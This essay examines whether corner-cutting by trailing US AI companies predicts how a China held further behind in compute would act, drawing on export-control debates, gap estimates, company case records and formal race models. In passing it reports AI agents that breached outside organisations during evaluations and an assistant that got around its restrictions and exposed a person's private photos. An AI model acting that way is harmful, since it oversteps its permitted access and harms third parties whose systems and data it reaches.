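# Does the behavior of trailing AI firms predict how a trailing state would act?

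## The claim, and how far China is behind

The United States leads the world in advanced AI, and China is second. American developers have built every frontier model (the most capable at a given date) since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Chinese companies follow some months later, with far less compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI, and the calculation they supply). The US government tries to keep that lead, mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

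One worry about this policy starts from American companies. Some US AI companies that fell behind their rivals released models with less safety work. If falling behind makes a company careless, it may make a country careless too, and then a policy of holding China back would make the second AI power more dangerous. In steps, the argument runs:

1. US AI companies that trailed took more risks than the companies that led.
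2. Trailing caused the extra risk-taking.
3. The same cause operates in states.
4. So a China held further behind would take more risks.

The first line rests on the record of which companies trailed, what they released and what testing they left out. The second needs more than that record, because a trailing company may take risks for another reason, such as having a founder who cares little about safety. The conduct of the US labs, covered next, is a test of both.

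Most of the difficulty is in the third line. A state does not go bankrupt, and it answers to military and intelligence bodies more than to customers. It can also use theft or subsidies to advance, and it regulates the labs on its own territory. Each of these differences could make companies a poor guide to how states behave, and earlier technology races give some evidence on whether they do. The fourth line is the conclusion, but the word "further" adds the assumption that the urge to take risks grows with the gap. That assumption calls for a separate look at the size of the gap, and then at what Chinese labs have done while short of chips.

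### What "behind" and "risk-taking" mean

A country or company can be behind in compute, in the capability of its best models, or in how widely its economy uses AI. Being behind in one doesn't always mean being behind in the others. In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI was behind OpenAI in capability while apparently using more compute. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, are that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over seven times as many as training OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index, 150.0 against 147.4. Epoch AI's estimate for R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that startled investors in January 2025, is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the Grok 4 figure.

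An American company can trail in capability and still have plenty of chips. China trails in both, and US policy targets its access to chips. Predicting China's behavior from that of trailing companies therefore requires the further assumption that a shortage of compute creates the same pressure as trailing in capability, which is not obvious.

China is not clearly behind in using AI across its economy. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers care less about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) than about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. By then, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. China also has nearly nine times the American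 volume of industrial robots, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by Fortune (2026). But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A government that believes the contest is about factories and adoption may not think it is losing, regardless of how its chatbots rank.

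"Risk-taking" can mean less safety work (fewer tests, weaker safeguards), hasty release (before a model's makers understand it), or hostile action against a rival, such as sabotage or the threat of force. The argument from companies concerns the first two. Fears about a trailing state often concern the third, and a company's release schedule is poor evidence for that because companies do not have armies. Someone who accepts all four lines above has therefore learned something about how carefully Chinese labs might test their models, but almost nothing about how China might act toward Taiwan.

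### Export controls, and the argument for a larger lead

Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring technology abroad, and the ones relevant here cover several stages of making an AI chip. Since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. US rules of October 2022 and 2023 restricted advanced AI chips and more of the tools for making them. In December 2024 the United States also banned sales of the very fast memory these chips need. The restrictions also change with politics. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, the US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, in January 2026, and the Chinese government then told Chinese companies to hold off buying it.

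The export controls are meant to slow Chinese AI by restricting its access to chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes them as half of a strategy whose other half is building up American compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any individual training run, which is why a country short of chips can still produce a few very good models. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but also to spur China to build its own chip industry. The Council on Foreign Relations instead stresses the risk of loosening them, because three million exported H200 chips would supply more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

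If the argument from companies holds, widening the gap would reduce safety, and a fair assessment of the controls would also have to weigh that harm against their benefits.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that a wider gap has a safety benefit. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wants the leading labs to slow down, but says they can slow only by as much as their lead. If they slow by more, he argues, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, which nobody is slowing, will pull ahead. He therefore wants democracies to keep the lead as large as possible, for the "breathing room". This is consistent with Anthropic's position as a company and with his earlier essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which treated DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as a reason to value chip controls more. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain commercially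 from tighter controls, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't identify a flaw in it.

Amodei's claim about what a leader can do with a lead is compatible with the argument from companies, which is about how a follower responds to one. If both are true, a larger gap makes the American labs safer and the Chinese labs less safe, and what matters is which effect is bigger. Amodei's claim also depends on the leader using its lead to slow down.

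People in Washington told Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI who studies Chinese AI, that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She argues that the required lead depends on how threatened people feel, and very little on benchmarks. Chinese models have tested behind American ones throughout the past year, but people still believe China is catching up because they turn to other supposed advantages, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that can't substitute for the advanced chips and memory it lacks. If every such advantage counts as a reason to wait, people can always use "get ahead first"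 to argue against slowing.

Some lead might be large enough, and Qian has not shown otherwise. Someone could specify it, for example as the number of months a particular piece of safety research needs. Until someone does, the safety benefit of a larger lead is only promised for later, while any harm to safety begins immediately.

Proposals to slow down also differ in how much they would slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed safety legislation would add 1 to 2% to the cost of a training run. If America could otherwise train a model ten times the size of China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times the size, so such rules would barely reduce its lead. Amodei's argument is about a larger slowdown, months of deliberate delay.

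### The gap in compute

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 3:1 to about 16:1, almost entirely because researchers counted different things.

The low figure is a count of chips. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each chip counts as one, including the models that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. CSIS noted that the gap in computing power would be larger because the American chips are better. According to Epoch AI data cited in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number from 2022 to June 2026, but less than 10% of the computing power.

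The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. In October 2026 it put the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate covers several years, so it understates the present trend. The American share of new computing power was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

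The gap is wider still when measured by who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That ratio of roughly 14 to 1 excludes smuggled chips and offshore rental, which US rules have generally permitted. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the median estimate would lower the ratio to about 9 to 1.

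In late 2026, 80,000 Hours gave 16 to 1 as a ratio of AI computing power in general. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the figure to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, where it refers only to compute for training, which is just part of what a country's data centers can do. The American advantage has grown, as the yearly shares of new computing power show, but by much less than the fivefold increase in a year that 3, 7, 14 and 16 would suggest if wrongly read as a series.

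National totals may also be the wrong measure. CSIS argued that China only has to gather enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans, and judged that it could already equal the largest US training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. Those clusters have since grown. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate covers only one site, which runs on Huawei's own chips, so it doesn't show how much a Chinese lab could assemble from every source.

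### The lag in capability

The gap in capability is usually measured by how many months earlier an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. Most of the figures cited are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed on that index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

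Later figures are close to this. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, a figure Heffernan again traces to the Institute for Progress, which used Epoch AI's index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. All of these figures go back to one index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

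The same article's figure of up to nine months is a forecast of the lag as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips in Asia and American labs get better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Nobody had measured a nine-month lag. Wang's range of six to nine months includes both numbers.

The choice of method alone can change the estimated lag by months. Labs release models at intervals, so there is seldom an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one. An analyst can use the nearest American model above or below it, or fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines. scaling01 prefers the fitted lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, about six points, and Epoch AI treats eight points as equivalent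 to about four months when it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Chinese labs make many of the best open-weight models, so one would expect this lag to be close to China's. The two differ by two or three months, which gives some idea of how imprecise these estimates are.

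The gap can look much smaller on a different measure. Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Fortune reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one there by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. The lead has narrowed considerably from over 300 points in May 2023, but votes on everyday questions are a weak test of the abilities that worry governments.

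Based on compute alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind, but they estimate that distillation closes about half of that gap, as if Chinese labs had four times as many chips. These estimates are consistent if each fourfold difference in compute is worth about six and a half months. By that rule, if tighter controls doubled the American compute advantage from 16:1 to 32:1, the lag would grow by a little over three months. The rule is rough and may not hold as methods change. Since 2023, the lag has already ranged from four to 14 months, so a three-month change would be well within its past variation.

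## What trailing US firms did, and how much it can show

Nearly all the evidence that AI companies grow careless when they fall behind comes from Google, xAI and Meta. Each has spent part of the time since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### The three companies

Google is the most useful case because it allows a comparison of the same company before and after it fell behind. It had done much of the research that made chatbots possible but had no chatbot on the market when ChatGPT appeared, so it trailed in products more than in science. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Employees said the leaders also decided that the public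 might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Google scores its products on their readiness for launch, and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that some passing scores could be lowered. Child safety still required 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias.

Google's chatbot, Bard, was an early test of the new approach. Employees who tried it reported that it gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and answers about scuba diving that could kill someone. In February 2023, one of them pleaded on an internal message board for Google not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March, Gennai overruled members of her own team who had found that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Google released it soon afterwards.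 Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. In the statement Bloomberg quotes, she didn't dispute the reviewers' findings.

Some of Google's problems predated ChatGPT, though. More than a dozen current and former employees named an earlier turning point, the departure of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led the ethical AI team. Google pushed them out in December 2020 and February 2021, when it was not trying to catch up with another company's chatbot. The code red does seem to have sped up releases. Before it, one former employee said, Google's own engineers could hardly access the company's best models.

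Google hurried again in early 2024. It had to pause the image generator in its Gemini chatbot because it was producing historically false pictures, including racially diverse Nazis (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said the cause was "mostly" a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Brin had no motive to invent this admission of a hasty release, but the pictures were an embarrassment and put nobody in danger.

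xAI's best-known lapse came in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's dangers and the tests it has run. At a summit in Seoul the year before, xAI had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and its assessments of their risks. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The missing card is therefore certain, and less safety work is an inference from it. It is a fairly natural inference, since an earlier version of Grok had begun praising Hitler the day before the launch, and Grok 4 turned out to be looking up Musk's opinions before answering political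 questions.

It is less clear that xAI was trailing at the time. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), xAI claimed top benchmark scores for the model at its launch. The claim is plausible because GPT-5, the model that beat Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, came out a month later. By April 2026 xAI had fallen behind, yet it published a card for its next flagship. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's usefulness for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If trailing made xAI careless, one would expect the card to be missing in 2026 rather than in 2025. Two releases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and approaching legal deadlines may explain the change, but the standard example of a careless trailing firm still comes from a month when xAI had some claim to the lead.

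Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday in April 2025, after a short delay. As developers examined it, Huang and Palazzolo concluded in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that Meta "may have rushed the release". The model had ranked near the top of LMArena (now called Arena), which ranks models by users' votes. Meta then acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version" there, The Decoder reported. LMArena complained that Meta had not made this clear and changed its rules, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*. The episode is evidence of haste and a flattering presentation, but not of weaker safety practices, because it doesn't show whether Meta tested Llama 4 for dangers any less than its predecessors. Meta also held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but for weak performance. Its engineers were struggling to make it much better than what Meta already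 had, according to Fortune (2025).

The three records therefore differ in strength as evidence. They show that Google's managers accepted a risk their own reviewers had warned against, xAI broke a promise to publish, and Meta rushed a product.

### Evidence against the pattern

In 2026 Meta was still behind, but it did the opposite of what the argument predicts. In April it postponed the release of Muse, a personal AI assistant that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. Meta wanted to make Muse more secure, and didn't launch it until 8 September. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay as proof that a lab can slow down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) and other accounts call Muse a model. The Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other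 apps* (2026), shows that Meta delayed the assistant. Muse Spark, the family of models underlying it, was already out.

Meta did delay the agent, but its caution had limits. A Meta vice president told Reuters that the extra work had brought the agent up to "the minimum bar". Employees were still reporting serious flaws in the week of the launch, including a test in which the agent got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private photos. Meta also first declined to publish the weights of Muse Spark, citing safety, but promised in August to open a version, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented open models as a way to challenge Chinese ones that were getting close to the American frontier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the decision to open a version looks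 more like the effect of competition than the agent's delay does.

Meanwhile the leaders also had serious accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI found that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation, according to its technical report on the incident. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. By early August, Fortune (2026) had counted at least three cases of AI models hacking other companies, one of which involved a Meta model.

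These incidents are weaker evidence about care than they look, because they depend on what a developer's systems can do as well as on how carefully it contains them. A careless lab will have no break-ins if its agents aren't capable of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed what their agents had done, while a company that publishes little may have had incidents that nobody outside knows about. So the incidents of summer 2026 don't show that leaders take more risks than followers, but they do rule out the simple version of the argument's first line, in which companies are safe while they lead.

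The leaders' promises support the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, still ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. But it also finds that those three, along with Meta, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach agreed danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Being behind does not explain why the three leaders made these changes. In the same index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while both companies were gaining on the leaders in capability.

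The argument's first claim, that trailing companies took more risks than leading ones, seems somewhat more likely than not to be true. The second, that they did so because they were trailing, has good support only in Google's case.

### Six possible causes

The behavior of these companies can help predict how a state would act only if whatever caused it would also affect states. At least six causes could explain what the companies did, and each would leave different evidence.

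If most of the prize goes to the winner, a follower has little to lose by gambling, and a leader with a close pursuer also has reason to hurry. Both should then hurry most where customers are about to commit to one supplier. Google's case partly fits. In April 2023, the month after Bard's launch, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, as the search engine on its devices. That report came too late to explain the code red, but it suggests that a large customer was open to switching. The leaders' weakened pledges also fit. But other evidence points to a market with room for several winners. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* describes a market in which price is becoming a decisive advantage for many users, and quotes an investment strategist who thinks a company can succeed without the best model.

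A second candidate comes from the study of organizations. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a firm judges itself against a target based on its own past results and those of comparable firms. It carries on as before until it misses the target, then starts looking for something new. March and Zur Shapira later argued that managers below target accept more risk, but that if they come to fear for the organization's survival, they may focus on that danger and turn cautious. On this theory, risk-taking should start when a company misses its own target and stop when it reaches it, even if a rival is still ahead. The code red fits this theory well because Google had long been first in search and in AI research, and it reacted within weeks of losing its place.

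But "risk" in that literature means uncertainty about results, and a company can take many such risks without endangering anyone else. After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. The theory predicts that firms below target will make large, uncertain bets like these, in which they risk money. Missing a target may push an organization to try something drastic without making it cut safety work in particular.

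Fear of insolvency could also cause such lapses, since owners who can lose no more than they invested may prefer a long shot to a slow failure. If so, the lapses should begin as cash runs low and end with a new round of funding. This can't explain Google or Meta. Neither was near bankruptcy, and Meta expects to spend over $130 billion on AI infrastructure and similar items in 2026. It could explain something about xAI, which depended on outside money before the merger, although no evidence ties the missing system card to its finances. The common objection that a state can't go bankrupt therefore rules out less of the evidence than one might expect, because bankruptcy wasn't the motive in the best-documented company case either.

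Investors can push a company to hurry even when it faces no threat of insolvency. If they do, releases should cluster before earnings reports and funding rounds, and companies whose founders hold most of the votes should hurry less. When Grok 4 came out, Axios wrote of investors' "wild expectations" of AI companies. But investors don't always push for speed. After Gemini's image generator failed, they sold Alphabet's stock until the company had lost $90 billion in value, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch procedures and more adversarial testing, as The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024) reported. In this case a trailing company tightened its procedures, at least on paper, because its investors had punished it for haste.

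Failures also do less harm to a company with less reputation to lose. If that explains the risk-taking, unknown companies should take the most risks, and a famous company should take more when it can distance its name from the product. Google, one of the most famous companies in the world, had been slow to release a chatbot, but employees tended to attribute this to its public commitment to ethics. Calling Bard an "experiment" looks like an attempt to limit the damage to Google's reputation if it failed. Reputation might also explain why Meta was careful with its assistant. An agent with access to people's email and payments can harm users who will know whom to blame, and Zuckerberg cited users' trust and legal liability as the incentives that keep labs careful. A missing system card probably does less damage to a company's reputation, because hardly any users would notice.

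Finally, a trailing firm's conduct may come from its founder. A reckless person might start a company late, run it carelessly and trail for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. If so, the company's conduct should stay the same as its position changes. Musk fits this explanation poorly. He has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for regulation, so his stated beliefs would predict a careful company, and xAI's paperwork changed between 2025 and 2026 under the same owner. Zuckerberg fits somewhat better. He has told an interviewer that it is "quite dangerous" for labs to train advanced models and keep them unreleased (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). He has also favored open models for years, although that view suits a company that competes on price. To the extent that temperament is the explanation, a state's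 conduct would depend on who governs it, and holding the state back would make no difference.

Google's case suggests two causes, a missed target and a threatened market. xAI's case fits almost any cause on the list, and the likely cause in Meta's case varies by product. The three companies may not share a cause, which would leave only one example of each.

### Why more companies would not help much

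Three companies are a small sample, and they did not act independently. All three were reacting to the success of ChatGPT and to the same two or three rivals. The same index funds own large stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Researchers also move between labs and take habits with them. Several left Google for competitors in the years after Gebru's departure, including Samy Bengio, who had overseen her work.

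US firms also answer to the same government. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 only to selected partners before releasing it to the public. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the request of the US government, which had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Both companies' restrictions were therefore mostly the government's decision, rather than independent choices by two firms to be careful. Approaching deadlines in American and European law may also have contributed to the fuller safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published.

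Statisticians have a standard correction for correlated observations. If there are n of them and the correlation between any two is r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Nobody has measured r for AI companies. If it were 0.5, three companies would count as 1.5 independent cases, four as 1.6, and a hundred as just under two.

Selection bias weakens this evidence further. Analysts discuss xAI and Llama 4 because something went wrong. A company that fell behind and kept testing as before would make no news, so analysts would not count it as a case. Even a perfect sample of American AI companies would show only how those companies behave, because it would include no governments.

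### How far the record should move an estimate

The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to show how this evidence would affect a belief about states.

Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that trailing makes a state take more risks. Suppose also that the company record is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, provided companies are a good guide to states. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by three gives 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

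That figure takes for granted that the evidence transfers, meaning that whatever drove the companies also operates in states. If it doesn't transfer, the company record is irrelevant and the estimate stays at 50%. The sensible estimate is an average of the two results, weighted by the chance of transfer. With a 30% chance, it is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 50%, or 57.5%. With an 80% chance it is 70%. (The calculation assumes that the company record is itself no evidence for or against transfer, which seems about right, since it contains no states.)

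A ratio of three may be generous, considering the doubts about xAI's position in 2025 and Meta's delay in 2026. Someone who finds the record more or less convincing can put in another ratio:

| How much likelier the company record is if the hypothesis is true | 30% chance of transfer | 80% chance of transfer | Certain transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| 3 times | 57.5% | 70% | 75% |
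| 10 times | 62% | 83% | 91% |

If there is only a 30% chance that evidence about companies transfers to states, collecting more of it soon stops helping. Even a record that would prove the hypothesis if it transferred would raise the estimate only to 65%. The moderate record, with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise it further if the chance of transfer were at least 80%. To predict how a trailing China would behave, it is therefore more useful to study whether companies resemble states than to collect more stories about xAI.

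The list of causes limits how likely transfer can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the companies' lapses came from something with no counterpart in a state, perhaps shareholder pressure. Then transfer can be at most 80% likely, and with a ratio of three the estimate can't go above 70%. Both limits fall further for every other cause that turns out to work differently in a government. The remaining steps have to estimate the chance of transfer.

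## How the size of the gap changes the incentive to take risks

In most of the mathematical models of technology races that economists and political scientists have built, risk-taking does not rise steadily as a competitor falls further behind. A competitor that is far enough behind often stops competing, and what a moderately trailing one does depends on how badly it wants to avoid losing. The conclusion that China would take more risks if it were held further behind therefore rests on an assumption that fails in most of these models. The models can't establish how a government will act, but they can show what would have to be true for a wider gap to produce more risk.

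### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. The full paper is a preliminary draft, so its details may change, but the summary on GovAI's website gives the same main result.

In each period, both states see how much the other knows about the technology, then decide whether to wait or deploy. Knowledge has three levels, and a state below the top has a fixed chance of moving up one level per period. A state at level one or two can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, and a state at level two can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level three the technology is safe and always works, so a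 state that waits may win safely, unless its rival wins first.

If there is a disaster, both states get −1, whichever of them caused it. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, or how bad each state thinks the other's victory would be. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The model leaves out governments that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and these could be more reckless than any state in it.

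Suppose the leader is at level two and the trailing state is at level one. The trailing state can deploy only at the limit of its knowledge, where the risk is highest. In one of the paper's numerical examples, deploying at the limit has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for a version one level below it. The trailing state will accept the higher risk only if enmity is high and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise it waits, because if it catches up to level two, it can deploy something just as powerful at the 1% risk.

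Whether the race becomes safer when the trailing state catches up depends on the enmity between the states multiplied by a measure of how well the trailing state's existing technology works. A gap is more dangerous than a tie when this product is high, and less dangerous when it is moderate. When it is very low, neither state deploys the technology until it is safe. Each factor must also exceed its own minimum. For example, even a state with a bitter enemy gains nothing by deploying a weapon that has almost no chance of working.

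The leader may become less careful too. If it expects the trailing state to gamble, it has a reason to deploy early and end the race before that state causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a failed deployment harms only the state that attempted it. The leader then has no such reason to hurry, but the main results still hold.

The model compares a gap of one level with a tie, and it does not express the gap in months. Stafford and colleagues caution against drawing a general rule from it about widening or narrowing gaps. When a trailing state is close to gambling, other countries might reduce the danger by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the trailing state gives up. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may work better than either approach.

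### A worked example

The following invented numbers illustrate why the incentive to cut corners can rise and then fall as the gap widens. Suppose a competitor's payoff is 1 for winning, −E for losing, and −10 for a disaster. E represents enmity, on a different scale from the one above. Cutting corners improves the competitor's chance of winning but brings a 5% chance of disaster.

A competitor that is well behind but still capable, with E = 2, has a 5% chance of winning if it is careful, so its expected payoff is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.85. If it is hasty and avoids a disaster, it has a 30% chance of winning. The expected payoff of haste is therefore 0.95 × (0.30 × 1 − 0.70 × 2) − 0.05 × 10 = −1.545, which is still negative but better than the payoff of being careful.

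The same calculation gives a different answer for a competitor that is nearly level, and for one that has almost no chance:

| Position | Chance of winning if careful, if hasty | Payoffs with E = 2 (careful, hasty) | Payoffs with E = 0.2 (careful, hasty) | Haste pays once E is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 45%, 50% | −0.65, −0.975 | 0.34, −0.12 | 6.3 |
| Behind but capable | 5%, 30% | −1.85, −1.545 | −0.14, −0.348 | 0.93 |
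| Far behind | 0%, 3% | −2, −2.31 | −0.2, −0.656 | 6.0 |

With E = 2, only the competitor in the middle, the capable laggard, cuts corners. With E = 0.2, none of them does. The last column gives the value of E at which each competitor would start cutting corners, which is far lower for the capable laggard than for the other two. But if losing is bad enough, even a competitor with almost no chance of winning will cut corners.

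The size of the gap affects these results only by changing how much cutting corners improves the competitor's chance of winning. The improvement is 25 percentage points in the middle row, but five when the competitor is close and three when it is far behind. These figures are assumptions, and they produce the pattern. If cutting corners raised the close competitor's chance from 45% to 70%, it would be the better choice there too when E is 2 (−0.405 against −0.65). Predicting what a company or a state will do therefore requires knowing how much cutting corners would improve its chances. The number of months it trails by is at best a rough guide to that.

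### When a close race is the dangerous one

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) reaches nearly the opposite result about the size of the gap. Its teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

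When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by enmity, e. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worth it only when s is above Δ/e, so the leader picks Δ/e, the highest safety level at which no team wants to overtake it.

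In this model, a wider gap always reduces the danger until the project is completely safe. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and so an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 reduces that chance to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 or more eliminates it. The danger comes only from the leader cutting corners, because the second team never builds anything.

The two models disagree mainly because they assume different things about how a race ends. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the side with the higher score always wins. A side that is slightly behind can therefore turn certain defeat into certain victory by sacrificing a little safety, while one that is far behind would lose even if it sacrificed all of it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a trailing state can win by luck, and its chance of doing so doesn't depend on how far ahead its rival is. Its attempt to win can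 also cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call their assumptions about how the race ends crucial, and they expect a different pattern if a race ends when one side gives up. Corner-cutting would then probably peak just before that point.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a frontrunner and a laggard in which the chance of winning depends on two separate quantities, the frontrunner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is. As uncertainty approaches zero, even the smallest advantage guarantees a win. The usual formula for this kind of model gives the laggard a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(gap / uncertainty)). With a gap of 1, the laggard has a 27% chance if uncertainty is 1, but less than 1% if uncertainty is 0.2. A lag of seven months could therefore leave a good chance of winning or almost none, depending on how predictable AI progress is, and there is no agreed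 measure of that.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. States compete less after learning that they are far apart and harder after learning that they are close. The paper also cites earlier work in which a competitor that learns it is far behind gives up the prize, which lowers the risk.

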